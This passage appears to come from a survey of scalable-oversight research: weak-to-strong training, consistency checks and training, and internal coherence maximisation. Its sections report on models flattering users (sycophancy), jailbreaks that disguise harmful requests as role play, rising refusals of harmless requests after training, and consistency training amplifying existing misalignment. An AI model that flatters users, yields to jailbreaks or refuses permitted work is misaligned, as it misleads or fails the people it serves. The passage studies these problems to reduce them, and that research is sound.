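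Further tests on full language models showed that equally accurate labellers can train very different students. The tests kept the number of errors fixed and changed only which questions the teacher got wrong. When the teacher was wrong on the longest questions, the student learned the mistakes quickly, but when the mistakes were random, the student's accuracy usually kept improving throughout training.

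In the most extreme test, the teacher's opinion appeared at the end of every question, so the student could imitate it by repeating a word in the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, though the confidence loss still helped considerably on a few tasks. No real labeller's errors are this easy to copy, but the size of the drop suggests that the original result of nearly 80% reflects both how good the method is and how hard the errors were to imitate.

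A student that has learned some of its teacher's errors may still represent the right answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the original model's activations was 72% accurate, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the teacher's labels and then trained a probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78% and was clearly more accurate than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, although the probe still needed correct labels to extract them.

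### Correct labels on easy questions only

A teacher that errs mainly on hard questions could skip them. Burns and colleagues also tested this easy-to-hard version, in which every training label is correct. They fine-tuned models only on chess puzzles below a certain difficulty, for example those rated under 800 on the scale that ranks chess players, and tested them on all puzzles. Fine-tuning improved the models' average performance, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

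In the language tasks, including harder questions in the training set generally raised accuracy, with the number of examples held fixed and all labels correct. Large models trained only on easy questions often still did well, but removing the questions a labeller might get wrong can lower accuracy. In chess, it removed the examples that would have taught the model most about the hard cases.

### When disagreement guarantees a gain

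Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must be better than its teacher, by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the teacher's labels. They call this amount the misfit. All errors in the theorem are average squared differences:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Suppose a student's activations are the same for two questions, so it has to give both the same score, and the correct score for both is 4. The teacher scores them 4 and 8. The student fits these scores best by giving 6 to both, and its misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The teacher's error is (0² + 4²)/2 = 8 and the student's is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, so the student improves on the teacher by 4, exactly its misfit. If the teacher had given 8 to both questions, the student would have given 8 too, with a misfit of zero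 and no improvement.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of answers is a point, and the squared error between two sets is the squared distance between their points. The student can reach only some of the points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the teacher. The proof assumes that the truth is one of the reachable points and that these points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

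The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The set of functions that the student can learn is convex. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer and leaves the activations alone.
- The student is able to represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the teacher over all the data, not just over a sample.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the second and third assumptions and adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the student's smallest possible error. The others shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

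The result is attractive because a developer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. But checking whether the student can represent the truth requires knowing them. A student that can't represent the truth will also disagree with its teacher, and that disagreement may reflect the student's own limitations.

The guarantee covers only the errors that the student is unable to fit. If it can represent "correct or confident" as easily as "correct", it will fit the labeller's 100 mistakes exactly, and the misfit will be zero. The limited probes in OpenAI's experiment had this problem, because their students could reproduce every mistake. (The next section covers a theory in which the student cannot copy a mistake without also getting neighbouring questions wrong.)

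Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy and to a wider family of losses called Bregman divergences. For cross-entropy, they measure the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Their theorem applies to a student that minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), but ordinary training minimises KL(teacher ‖ student).

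The order affects what the student learns. Suppose the student must again give one answer to two questions, and the teacher gives "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. Ordinary training leads the student to their average, 0.745. The reverse order averages the log-odds, which gives about 0.91, so labels on which the teacher is very confident have more influence. A guarantee for a student trained with the reverse order does not necessarily apply to one trained in the ordinary way.

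Classifiers with a logistic final layer do not form a convex set either. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of *k* such layers, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows. They report that about 100 layers were enough for the gain to track the misfit on real language and image data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that does not need convexity.

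Neither theorem directly describes OpenAI's main experiments, which used ordinary cross-entropy and adjusted the whole network. But the theorems offer an explanation for why students in those experiments gained most when they copied their teachers least.

### Other ways for a student to improve

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three ways a student can outperform its teacher, using models simple enough to analyse exactly.

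In the first, teacher and student are both linear models trained by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training data. In the set-up of Moniri and Hassani, the best λ for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of training examples. With a noise variance of 0.5, 200 features and 400 examples, the best λ is 0.25.

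A teacher whose penalty is below the best value fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct part of the resulting error. If the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small penalty works. If it has fewer examples than features, the penalty may have to lie within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works. But if the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, the student cannot do better than the teacher.

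In the second mechanism, the student's penalty treats features differently from the teacher's and suits the task better. This can help even if the teacher's own penalty was the best available. Better pretraining or an architecture that fits the task could give a student this advantage.

The third mechanism involves small neural networks and a task with an easy part that is specific to the task and a hard part that is common to many tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the teacher's labels, so it can do the whole task.

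Only the third mechanism closely resembles OpenAI's explanation, in which the labels indicate the task and the student supplies knowledge that the teacher lacks. In the first, the student has no knowledge beyond the teacher's and only removes noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and student that differ only in their data. Both are linear models with the same features and no penalty, yet the student can still improve on its teacher, depending only on how many examples the teacher labels. A positive PGR therefore does not establish that a student has used knowledge that its teacher lacks.

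### Why a strong enough student might still learn the errors

EleutherAI offers a Bayesian interpretation. Since the teacher's flawed rule predicts the labels better than the truth does, a student that still learns the truth must have had a strong prior preference for it, which could come from pretraining. Enough labels will outweigh that preference, just as enough wrong labels would outweigh a preference for the direct translator.

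This argument holds only if the student can represent the teacher's behaviour as a whole, which takes more than knowing every rule the teacher knows. Suppose a teacher is undecided between "the coin always lands heads" and "the coin always lands tails", and picks one of the two at random for each label. A student that knows only these two rules cannot predict the resulting mixture of heads and tails. Similarly, a computer needs far more processing power to emulate an old games console than the console itself had.

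A student may therefore need to be much more capable than its teacher to imitate the teacher well. The largest students at OpenAI may not have been capable enough, which would fit the finding that they copied fewer errors than smaller students. The argument does not show how capable a student must be, or that the trend will continue beyond that point. If the trend reverses, a method that relies on the student's inability to copy will work less well as models improve.

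One proposed remedy is to limit the total weight of the teacher's labels. If the first label had a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, even infinitely many labels would count for no more than two full ones. In a real schedule the weights would fall more slowly, but their total would still be limited. The student could then learn from the labels which task to do without receiving enough evidence to abandon its prior preference for the truth. Someone would still have to decide how much total weight to give the labels, and the student would need to prefer the truth already.

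### How well small models stand in for people

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiment and people supervising a model more capable than they are. The first is that human errors may be easier to imitate. Language models learn from writing full of human judgements, so a future model is likely to represent what people would say about a question. The student in the experiment was less likely to represent what its supervisor, a small GPT model, would say. The reported scores could therefore be too optimistic.

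The other difference is how the student acquired its abilities. The pretraining text probably included questions much like those in the language tasks, with good human answers, so fine-tuning might only have had to bring out something the student had seen people do. No such examples would exist for superhuman abilities, and a model might have learned them in a way that is harder to bring out.

The photograph experiment partly addresses this second concern. Its students were image models trained on unlabelled pictures, so they had never seen anyone classify a picture. They still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. However, the teacher was another image model, so the experiment does not address the first concern. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the first concern by having schoolchildren aged about eight or nine label data for the strongest models.

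Success is also easier to measure in experiments than in practice. The researchers repeatedly checked their students against correct answers while developing their methods, though they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. EleutherAI points out that people supervising a more capable model would need to check whether it had generalised as they hoped, which takes answers more reliable than the labels. Because results varied so much between tasks, success on questions with known answers is only weak evidence that a method will work on a new kind of question.

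A more basic objection is that a student perhaps should not override its teacher's preferences. In reward modelling, a label records which reply someone preferred. Many people would be relieved if a powerful model imitated human preferences exactly instead of replacing them with ones it considered more correct. On this view, the low PGR for reward modelling could be a good result.

In the experiment, the correct labels were people's choices, and the teacher was a small model that predicted those choices imperfectly. When the student successfully overrode the teacher, it came closer to what people had chosen. The objection applies when people are the teacher, because no other labels then define what they really preferred.

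The usual argument for overriding people is that they may know what outcome they want but not which action would lead to it. Someone who holds the objection can also reply that if people no longer understand the options, their labels are close to random, and a developer would do better to describe the desired outcome in words than to train on them.

Recchia and colleagues found that people who could not judge an answer tended to trust it, which is a reason to doubt that the labels would be random. Labels biased in this way would be worse than random ones, because a student can average out random errors.

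*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by one of the researchers behind the experiment, describes training a model on questions that people can answer, so that it learns the concept of truth and applies it to questions that they can't. This is a narrower aim than correcting people's values. Burns and colleagues likewise list targets such as whether a statement is true, whether a program has a security flaw and whether an action endangers lives. The answers don't depend on what the labeller would say, so a student can be right where its teacher is wrong. When a label expresses a pure preference, calling it a mistake requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a higher PGR cannot provide one.

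## Requiring the same answer to equivalent problems

In weak-to-strong training, students improved most when their teachers' errors were hard to copy. A developer can make errors harder to copy by requiring the model to give the same answer to equivalent problems (those that must have the same answer, such as two wordings of one question). If the labeller mislabels one of five wordings, a model that must answer all five alike can match the wrong label only by contradicting the four right ones.

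### The formal requirement

Let *y*(*x*) be the correct answer to problem *x*, and *f*(*x*) the model's answer. Let *T* be a set of transformations that preserve the correct answer, so that *y*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*(*x*) for every problem *x* and every *t* in *T*. The requirement is then

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* and every *t* in *T*.

Whoever checks this has to know that the transformations preserve the answer, but not what the answer is.

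*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a more general definition. If a relation *P* between problems guarantees a relation *Q* between their correct answers, then a model is inconsistent when *P* holds for some problems but *Q* fails for its answers to them. For equivalent problems, *P* means "have the same answer" and *Q* means "are equal".

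Paraphrases are the most familiar example of equivalent problems. Fluri and colleagues ask whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will "fall below 50% by 2035", then ask the same thing in other words. In chess, they swap White's and Black's pieces in mirror image, which leaves the player to move with the same chances of winning. If a position has no pawns or castling rights, they can also rotate or reflect the board. The options of a multiple-choice question can also be reordered. This may change the letter of the right option from A to C, so the check has to compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters.

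A model that answers "yes" to every problem always gives equivalent problems the same answer. A consistency requirement can therefore only supplement the labels, or some other source of information about which answers are correct.

### Rules that relate different questions

Other consistency requirements relate questions whose answers differ, such as the rule about a statement and its negation that contrast-consistent search uses. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studied rules of this kind on a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" implies "John is travelling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. This rule constrains three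 answers together, but the answers are not all the same, so a majority vote among them would make no sense.

Li and colleagues found that a model that scored about 90% on a standard test broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied. They turned each rule into a training penalty. For the rule that *H* contradicts *P* whenever *P* contradicts *H*, the penalty is |log *c*(*P*, *H*) − log *c*(*H*, *P*)|, where *c*(*P*, *H*) is the probability the model gives to *P* contradicting *H*. A model trained with this penalty on 1% of the labels broke the rule on 7.5% of sentence pairs, compared with 18.1% for a model trained on all the labels without the penalty.

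The penalties hardly changed accuracy. With all the labels and all the penalties, the model scored 90.2% and 84.2% on the two test sets, compared with 90.3% and 84.0% for a model that had the same amount of training without penalties. Part of the gain in consistency came from answering "neutral" more often. Of 100,000 unlabelled pairs, the number the model called neutral in both directions rose from about 39,000 to 73,000. Without any labels, the penalties can push every answer to "neutral", so Li and colleagues think some labels are necessary.

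### Five wordings of each problem

Suppose each problem has five wordings, and a labeller labels all of them but gets 20% of the labels wrong. The model must give the same answer to all five wordings of a problem. It agrees with the most labels by giving the majority answer, so training favours that answer.

If the errors are independent across wordings, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five labels are wrong. The probability of this is

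10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

so 5.8% of the answers are wrong. If the labeller instead errs on a problem whatever its wording, all five labels are wrong together and the error rate stays at 20%.

Real labellers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they get 10% of problems wrong in every wording and make independent errors on the rest. Their error rate on the remaining 90% must be 1/9 to give 20% overall. The majority answer is wrong on about 1.2% of these problems, which is 1.0% of all problems, so 11.0% of majority answers are wrong.

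| How the wrong labels are spread | Labels wrong | Answers wrong after the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five wordings, on half of the problems | 20% | 0% |
| Independently across wordings | 20% | 5.8% |
| Every wording of 10% of problems, independently on the rest | 20% | 11.0% |
| Every wording of 20% of problems | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five wordings, on a third of the problems | 20% | 33.3% |

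The requirement can also make things worse, as the last row shows. If the labeller is wrong about most wordings of a problem, the wrong majority answer overrides the correct labels.

Adding more wordings reduces only the errors that vary between wordings. Fifteen wordings would reduce the 5.8% to about 0.4%, but the 11.0% could never fall below 10%, because the labeller is wrong about 10% of problems in every wording. A developer cannot tell from the labels how large this share is. In the third row, all five labels agree on about 60% of problems, and the pattern of agreement would be exactly the same if the labeller were right about that 10% in every wording.

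The vote can correct systematic errors as well as random ones. The labeller of the 1,000 answers systematically approves wrong answers that sound confident. If a program rewrites each answer in four hesitant versions, the labeller approves the confident version of a wrong answer but rejects the other four. If the program rewords the answers but keeps their confident tone, the labeller approves all five. The requirement can therefore correct a systematic error if the transformations change the feature that causes it and most versions of the problem lack that feature.

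This may be why penalising students for answering two wordings of a question differently did not help in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. If the small teachers mostly got the same questions wrong however they were worded, the penalty had little to correct.

### Why a consistent student cannot copy errors cheaply

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove a result that does not depend on counting votes. They give every problem *x* a neighbourhood *N*(*x*), such as all its fluent paraphrases. A student is robust at *x* if it gives *x* and all its neighbours the same answer, which is the equivalence requirement applied to one problem.

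A problem is good if the teacher labels it correctly and bad if the teacher labels it wrongly. If a student copies the teacher's error on a bad problem and is robust there, it also gives the wrong answer to all of that problem's neighbours. It therefore disagrees with the teacher's labels on any neighbours that are good.

Lang and colleagues measure how far this is true with a property called expansion. Consider only problems with one particular correct answer, and take any set *U* that contains more than a share *q* of the good ones. Expansion with constant *c* means that

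P(*N*(*U*) | bad) > *c* × P(*U* | good).

The left side is the share of bad problems that have a neighbour in *U*. If *c* is 0.8 and *U* is any half of the good problems, more than 40% of the bad problems must have a neighbour in *U*. The theorem requires this only for sets that correspond to functions the student could learn.

Let α be the share of problems that the teacher labels wrongly, *d* the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and *u* the share on which the student is not robust. The main bound is

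student's error ≤ 2α*u* / (1 − 2α) + *d* + α(1 − 3*c*/2).

The student's true error is at most the sum of a penalty for inconsistency, the student's disagreement with the teacher, and the teacher's error rate reduced according to how well the problems expand. The bound assumes that α is below one half and *q* is below ¾(1 − 2α). It also assumes that the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 of the problems. This condition excludes students that are consistent but have learned something else entirely.

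Suppose that the teacher is wrong on 20% of problems, *c* is 0.8, and the student is robust everywhere. The bound becomes *d* − 0.04, so a student that disputes 15% of the labels is wrong on at most 11% of problems. Every wrong label the student accepts is also an error of its own, so its error is at least 0.2 − *d*. Both limits can hold only if *d* is at least 0.12, which means the student must dispute at least 12% of the labels, whereas it could copy every label if *c* were zero.

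More disagreement with the teacher weakens the guarantee here, whereas it increased the guaranteed gain in the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues. Expansion already accounts for the disagreement that consistency forces on the student, and any further disagreement may come from the student's own mistakes.

The five wordings fit this theory. When the labeller gets a problem wrong in every wording, the bad versions have no good neighbours, so *c* is zero and the theory does not guarantee any improvement. When the labeller gets 10% of problems wrong in every wording, those problems account for half of all the bad labels. At most half of the bad versions can then have good neighbours, so *c* cannot exceed one half.

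Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student given only the words each review contained could copy this rule exactly by giving weight to just those two words. Such a student would not be robust, since a paraphrase can drop either word. The student in the experiment was a linear probe on a pretrained language model's activations, which change less when someone rewords a review.

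| Reviews that the teacher labelled | Measured expansion *c* | Teacher's error | Calculated bound | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected its teacher on the negative reviews, where expansion was high, but not on the positive ones. The calculation, using a tighter version of the bound, predicted this difference. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews with no label, with errors of 16% and 29%, because these reviews have labelled neighbours.

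The experiment covers one dataset, and the search for the set with the worst expansion was only approximate. Measuring expansion also requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so although the theory explains when a student will improve, a developer without an answer key can't use it to check whether theirs will. Robustness at every neighbour is also a strong requirement, but Lang and colleagues prove a second version for students that give most problems the same answer as most of their neighbours, as long as the expansion does not depend on a few rare neighbours.

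### Consistency as a test

Consistency checks can also find errors without correcting them. Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. The engine rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They compared its ratings of positions that must have the same value. Most of the positions came from real games, but the researchers generated the positions without pawns at random.

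| Change to the position | Positions | Ratings differ by over 0.1 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. An amateur could see that the engine was wrong about at least one of the two boards, though perhaps not which one. Large errors were rare, but a search that gradually altered positions to make the estimates disagree found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

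Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, using 104 questions with three paraphrases each. The highest and lowest answers across the wordings of a question differed by more than 0.2 for 30.8% of the questions with GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.5% with GPT-4. Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many large differences, so most of the large differences between paraphrases were due to the wording.

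In one test, a legal model predicted whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision. But when the researchers paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped, compared with only 7% of its "violation" decisions. Bail decisions called for a different kind of rule, because cases with better and worse criminal records are not equivalent. The rule was that a worse record should never help the suspect. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, refusing them bail but granting it when the researchers made their records worse.

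It is less clear how much a good result on such tests reveals about accuracy. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut its consistency failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. But Fluri and colleagues found that, among chess engines of different designs, stronger engines were not necessarily more consistent.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured the connection between consistency and accuracy. They applied ten consistency checks, including paraphrase, to forecasters built from eight language models, using questions whose outcomes were known to the researchers but not to the models. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

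They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For two wordings of one question with forecasts *p* and *q*, their formula for negation translates into

−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.01, the threshold used for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.11 give about 0.06. Both pairs differ by ten percentage points, but the difference matters more when one forecast is close to zero.

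More consistent forecasters were also more accurate on average. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as one on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little information. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked it several related questions and adjusted the answers until no trader could profit from the differences. The forecaster did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and it became no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but those of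 the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The likely explanation is that knowledge produces consistency. A forecaster that knows more about an election will give similar answers however someone asks about it, but making two poor forecasts agree adds no knowledge. Consistency may therefore be a better guide to accuracy among models that were not trained to be consistent.

### Training a model on its own unbiased answers

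Consistency training has worked better against errors caused by irrelevant content in the prompt. The most studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It resembles labeller imitation because the model gives the answer the user would approve of.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions, often with step-by-step reasoning, from prompts that contained no hint. They then added a remark in which the user suggests an answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response, *y*, to this biased prompt. The training penalty is −log P(*y* | biased prompt). This training doesn't require knowing the right answers. The researchers chose the suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes correct and the model would learn to ignore the suggestion rather than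 oppose it.

They trained the model on 10,000 such examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions, then tested it on other sets of questions. For most biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it than when the prompt did not. They also trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts only.

| Source of the bias | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
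|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks the wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

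Training reduced the bias it targeted by 86% and the other eight biases by an average of 37%. The researchers also read 971 responses to exam questions that were too hard for them to answer. Before training, 27.2% of the responses defended the suggested wrong answer with a coherent argument, and afterwards 15.1% did. Such arguments are the most likely to deceive a labeller, and the method made them rarer without anyone having to refute them.

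Accuracy on clean prompts was 62.9% for the original model, 61.5% after consistency training and 61.1% for the control. On a set of tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have learned to disregard users even when it should follow them. The training also did not make the model's answers more consistent between paraphrases of a question.

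The method hardly affected the bias towards one position in a list. Chua and colleagues point out that it needs a prompt without the bias, and nobody can list two options in no order at all. A developer could instead ask in both orders and combine the answers, as in the majority vote. (The section on automated search describes a method that uses this symmetry.)

Bias-augmented consistency training uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as the target for its answer to the biased prompt. It can therefore remove errors caused by the hint, but not errors the model already makes without it. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of clean questions and on 40% when a user suggests a wrong answer. Perfect training would reduce the error rate with the suggestion to 20% and leave the rate on clean questions unchanged.

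Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They compared it with activation consistency training, which works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. Activation consistency training penalises the squared difference between the activations from the clean and biased prompts, over the text that the two prompts share at the end. To see whether this could work, they first copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the biased one. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

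| Model | Avoids the suggested wrong answer: before / output training / activation training | Accuracy on clean questions: before / output training / activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 80.0% / 82.4% | 76.9% / 78.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 79.5% / 80.1% | 81.4% / 82.3% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 89.2% / 86.7% | 90.3% / 89.1% / 87.8% |

The gains on Gemini were small, perhaps because it was already fairly resistant. Training the model on its own answers mattered more. When the researchers trained Gemini on responses that the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for the same purpose, its accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

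Irpan and colleagues also applied both methods to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. Training on outputs reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. It also reduced the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set. Training on activations lowered this share only to 95.2%, but 52.2% of jailbreaks still succeeded. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

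The jailbreak experiments used only examples in which the model had refused the undisguised request. This filter requires judging which of the model's answers are good, so a reliable labeller is still needed, but now for the undisguised requests. Without the filter, the method could teach a model to be consistently unsafe. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Africa and Mani showed that consistency training can worsen misalignment that a model already has. *Position* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models built for controlled experiments.

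### Who decides which problems are equivalent

In chess, it follows from the rules that a mirrored position is worth the same as the original, but with language someone has to judge whether two questions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues used language models to write paraphrases and checked them by hand, but concede that they may have missed some that a reader could take to describe different events. Even the two versions of the question about bananas are equivalent only if "by 2035" and "before 2035" mean the same.

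Paleka and colleagues needed thousands of related questions, so they used a language model to write them and a separate query to reject those that did not fit the rule. They generated the questions with GPT-4o, which they also tested as a forecaster. If a model fails to make a distinction when it writes a paraphrase, it may also fail to make it when it answers, and its answers will then pass the check.

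Wrong judgements of equivalence set a minimum error rate for a consistent model. If yes-or-no questions are grouped into pairs judged equivalent, but 5% of the pairs actually have opposite answers, a perfectly consistent model must get one question wrong in each of those pairs. It will be wrong on at least 2.5% of the questions, even if every label is correct.

These mistakes do more damage when they are systematic. A labeller might regard "the tenant must give notice" and "the tenant should give notice" as the same clause. Suppose one group of five contracts has one "must" and four "should"s. Asked about each contract separately, the labeller correctly marks notice as compulsory in the first and optional in the others. The majority vote then makes notice optional in all five, replacing a correct label with a wrong one. The model's five answers now match, so a consistency check based on the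 same grouping would not detect the error.

Consistency training against sycophancy depends on a similar judgement, that the user's remark is irrelevant to the answer. This is true when the user guesses at the answer to an exam question, but not when a nurse reports a symptom that the question left out. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that they did not test for this exhaustively.

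A biased judge can also leave out pairs that belong in the set. A labeller who trusts confident answers may feel that a hesitant version makes a weaker claim, and so decide that it isn't a paraphrase. The remaining versions would then all be confident, and the labeller would approve a wrong answer in every one.

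## Internal coherence maximisation: labels chosen because they fit together

Consistency requirements can only supplement some other source of information about which answers are correct. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) uses a pretrained language model's own predictions as that source and does without a labeller altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and few labels contradict each other. They then train the model on those labels. (Jiaxin Wen also led the RLHF study in the first section.)

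Because the method uses no labeller, it has no labelling errors to account for. It instead assumes that the model already has the concept the developer has in mind, and that labels following this concept fit together better than any others.

### How the method scores a set of labels

Let *D* be a set of examples *x*₁, *x*₂, … with labels *y*₁, *y*₂, …. Its score is

*U*(*D*) = α × *M*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

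The first term is mutual predictability:

*M*(*D*) = Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples).

A program computes each term of this sum by putting all the other examples and their labels in the model's prompt, adding *xᵢ*, and reading the probability that the model gives to *yᵢ*. The sum is high if all the labels fit a single idea that the model can detect.

The second term, *I*(*D*), counts contradictions, which are pairs of labels that break a logical rule. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and two solutions to a maths problem cannot both be right if their final answers differ. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to avoiding contradictions.

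Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Language models tend to continue patterns in the prompt. If the prompt labels three claims "true", a model may predict "true" for the fourth regardless of the claim's content. This table uses invented probabilities to show the effect, and the scores use α = 1.

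| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | *M*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

Labelling every claim true gives the highest predictability, but it is useless. It is also inconsistent, because claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so *I*(*D*) is 4 for these labels, and the sensible labels in the second row score highest overall. The rules don't distinguish between the last three rows, which all make exactly one claim in each pair true. The choice between those rows depends on what the model already associates with harmlessness.

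The penalty has to be large enough to change which labels score highest. Wen and colleagues usually start with α at 50, which in this example would again give the useless labels the higher score, at −14.3 against −44.6. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly. A model could also give useless labels that break no rule, for example by calling every solution in the maths task wrong.

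### The search

For 2,560 true-or-false examples there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score. The search therefore builds up one set gradually:

1. The program picks a few examples, usually eight, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that a rule connects to labelled ones are about 100 times as likely to come up.
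3. It gives this example the label that the model considers most probable, given the current labels.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries every consistent way of labelling that pair and adopts the best one, provided this raises the score.
5. It compares the score with the score before step 3. If the score rose, the changes stay. If it fell by Δ, they stay with probability exp(−Δ/*T*).
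6. It lowers *T* slightly and returns to step 2.

The temperature *T* starts at 10. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted in the first round but 33% in the hundredth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

Repairing contradictions before step 5 serves a similar purpose. If the existing labels are wrong but agree with one another, a correct new label would contradict them, and the program might reject it if it scored it immediately. The repair first tests whether changing the old labels would raise the score.

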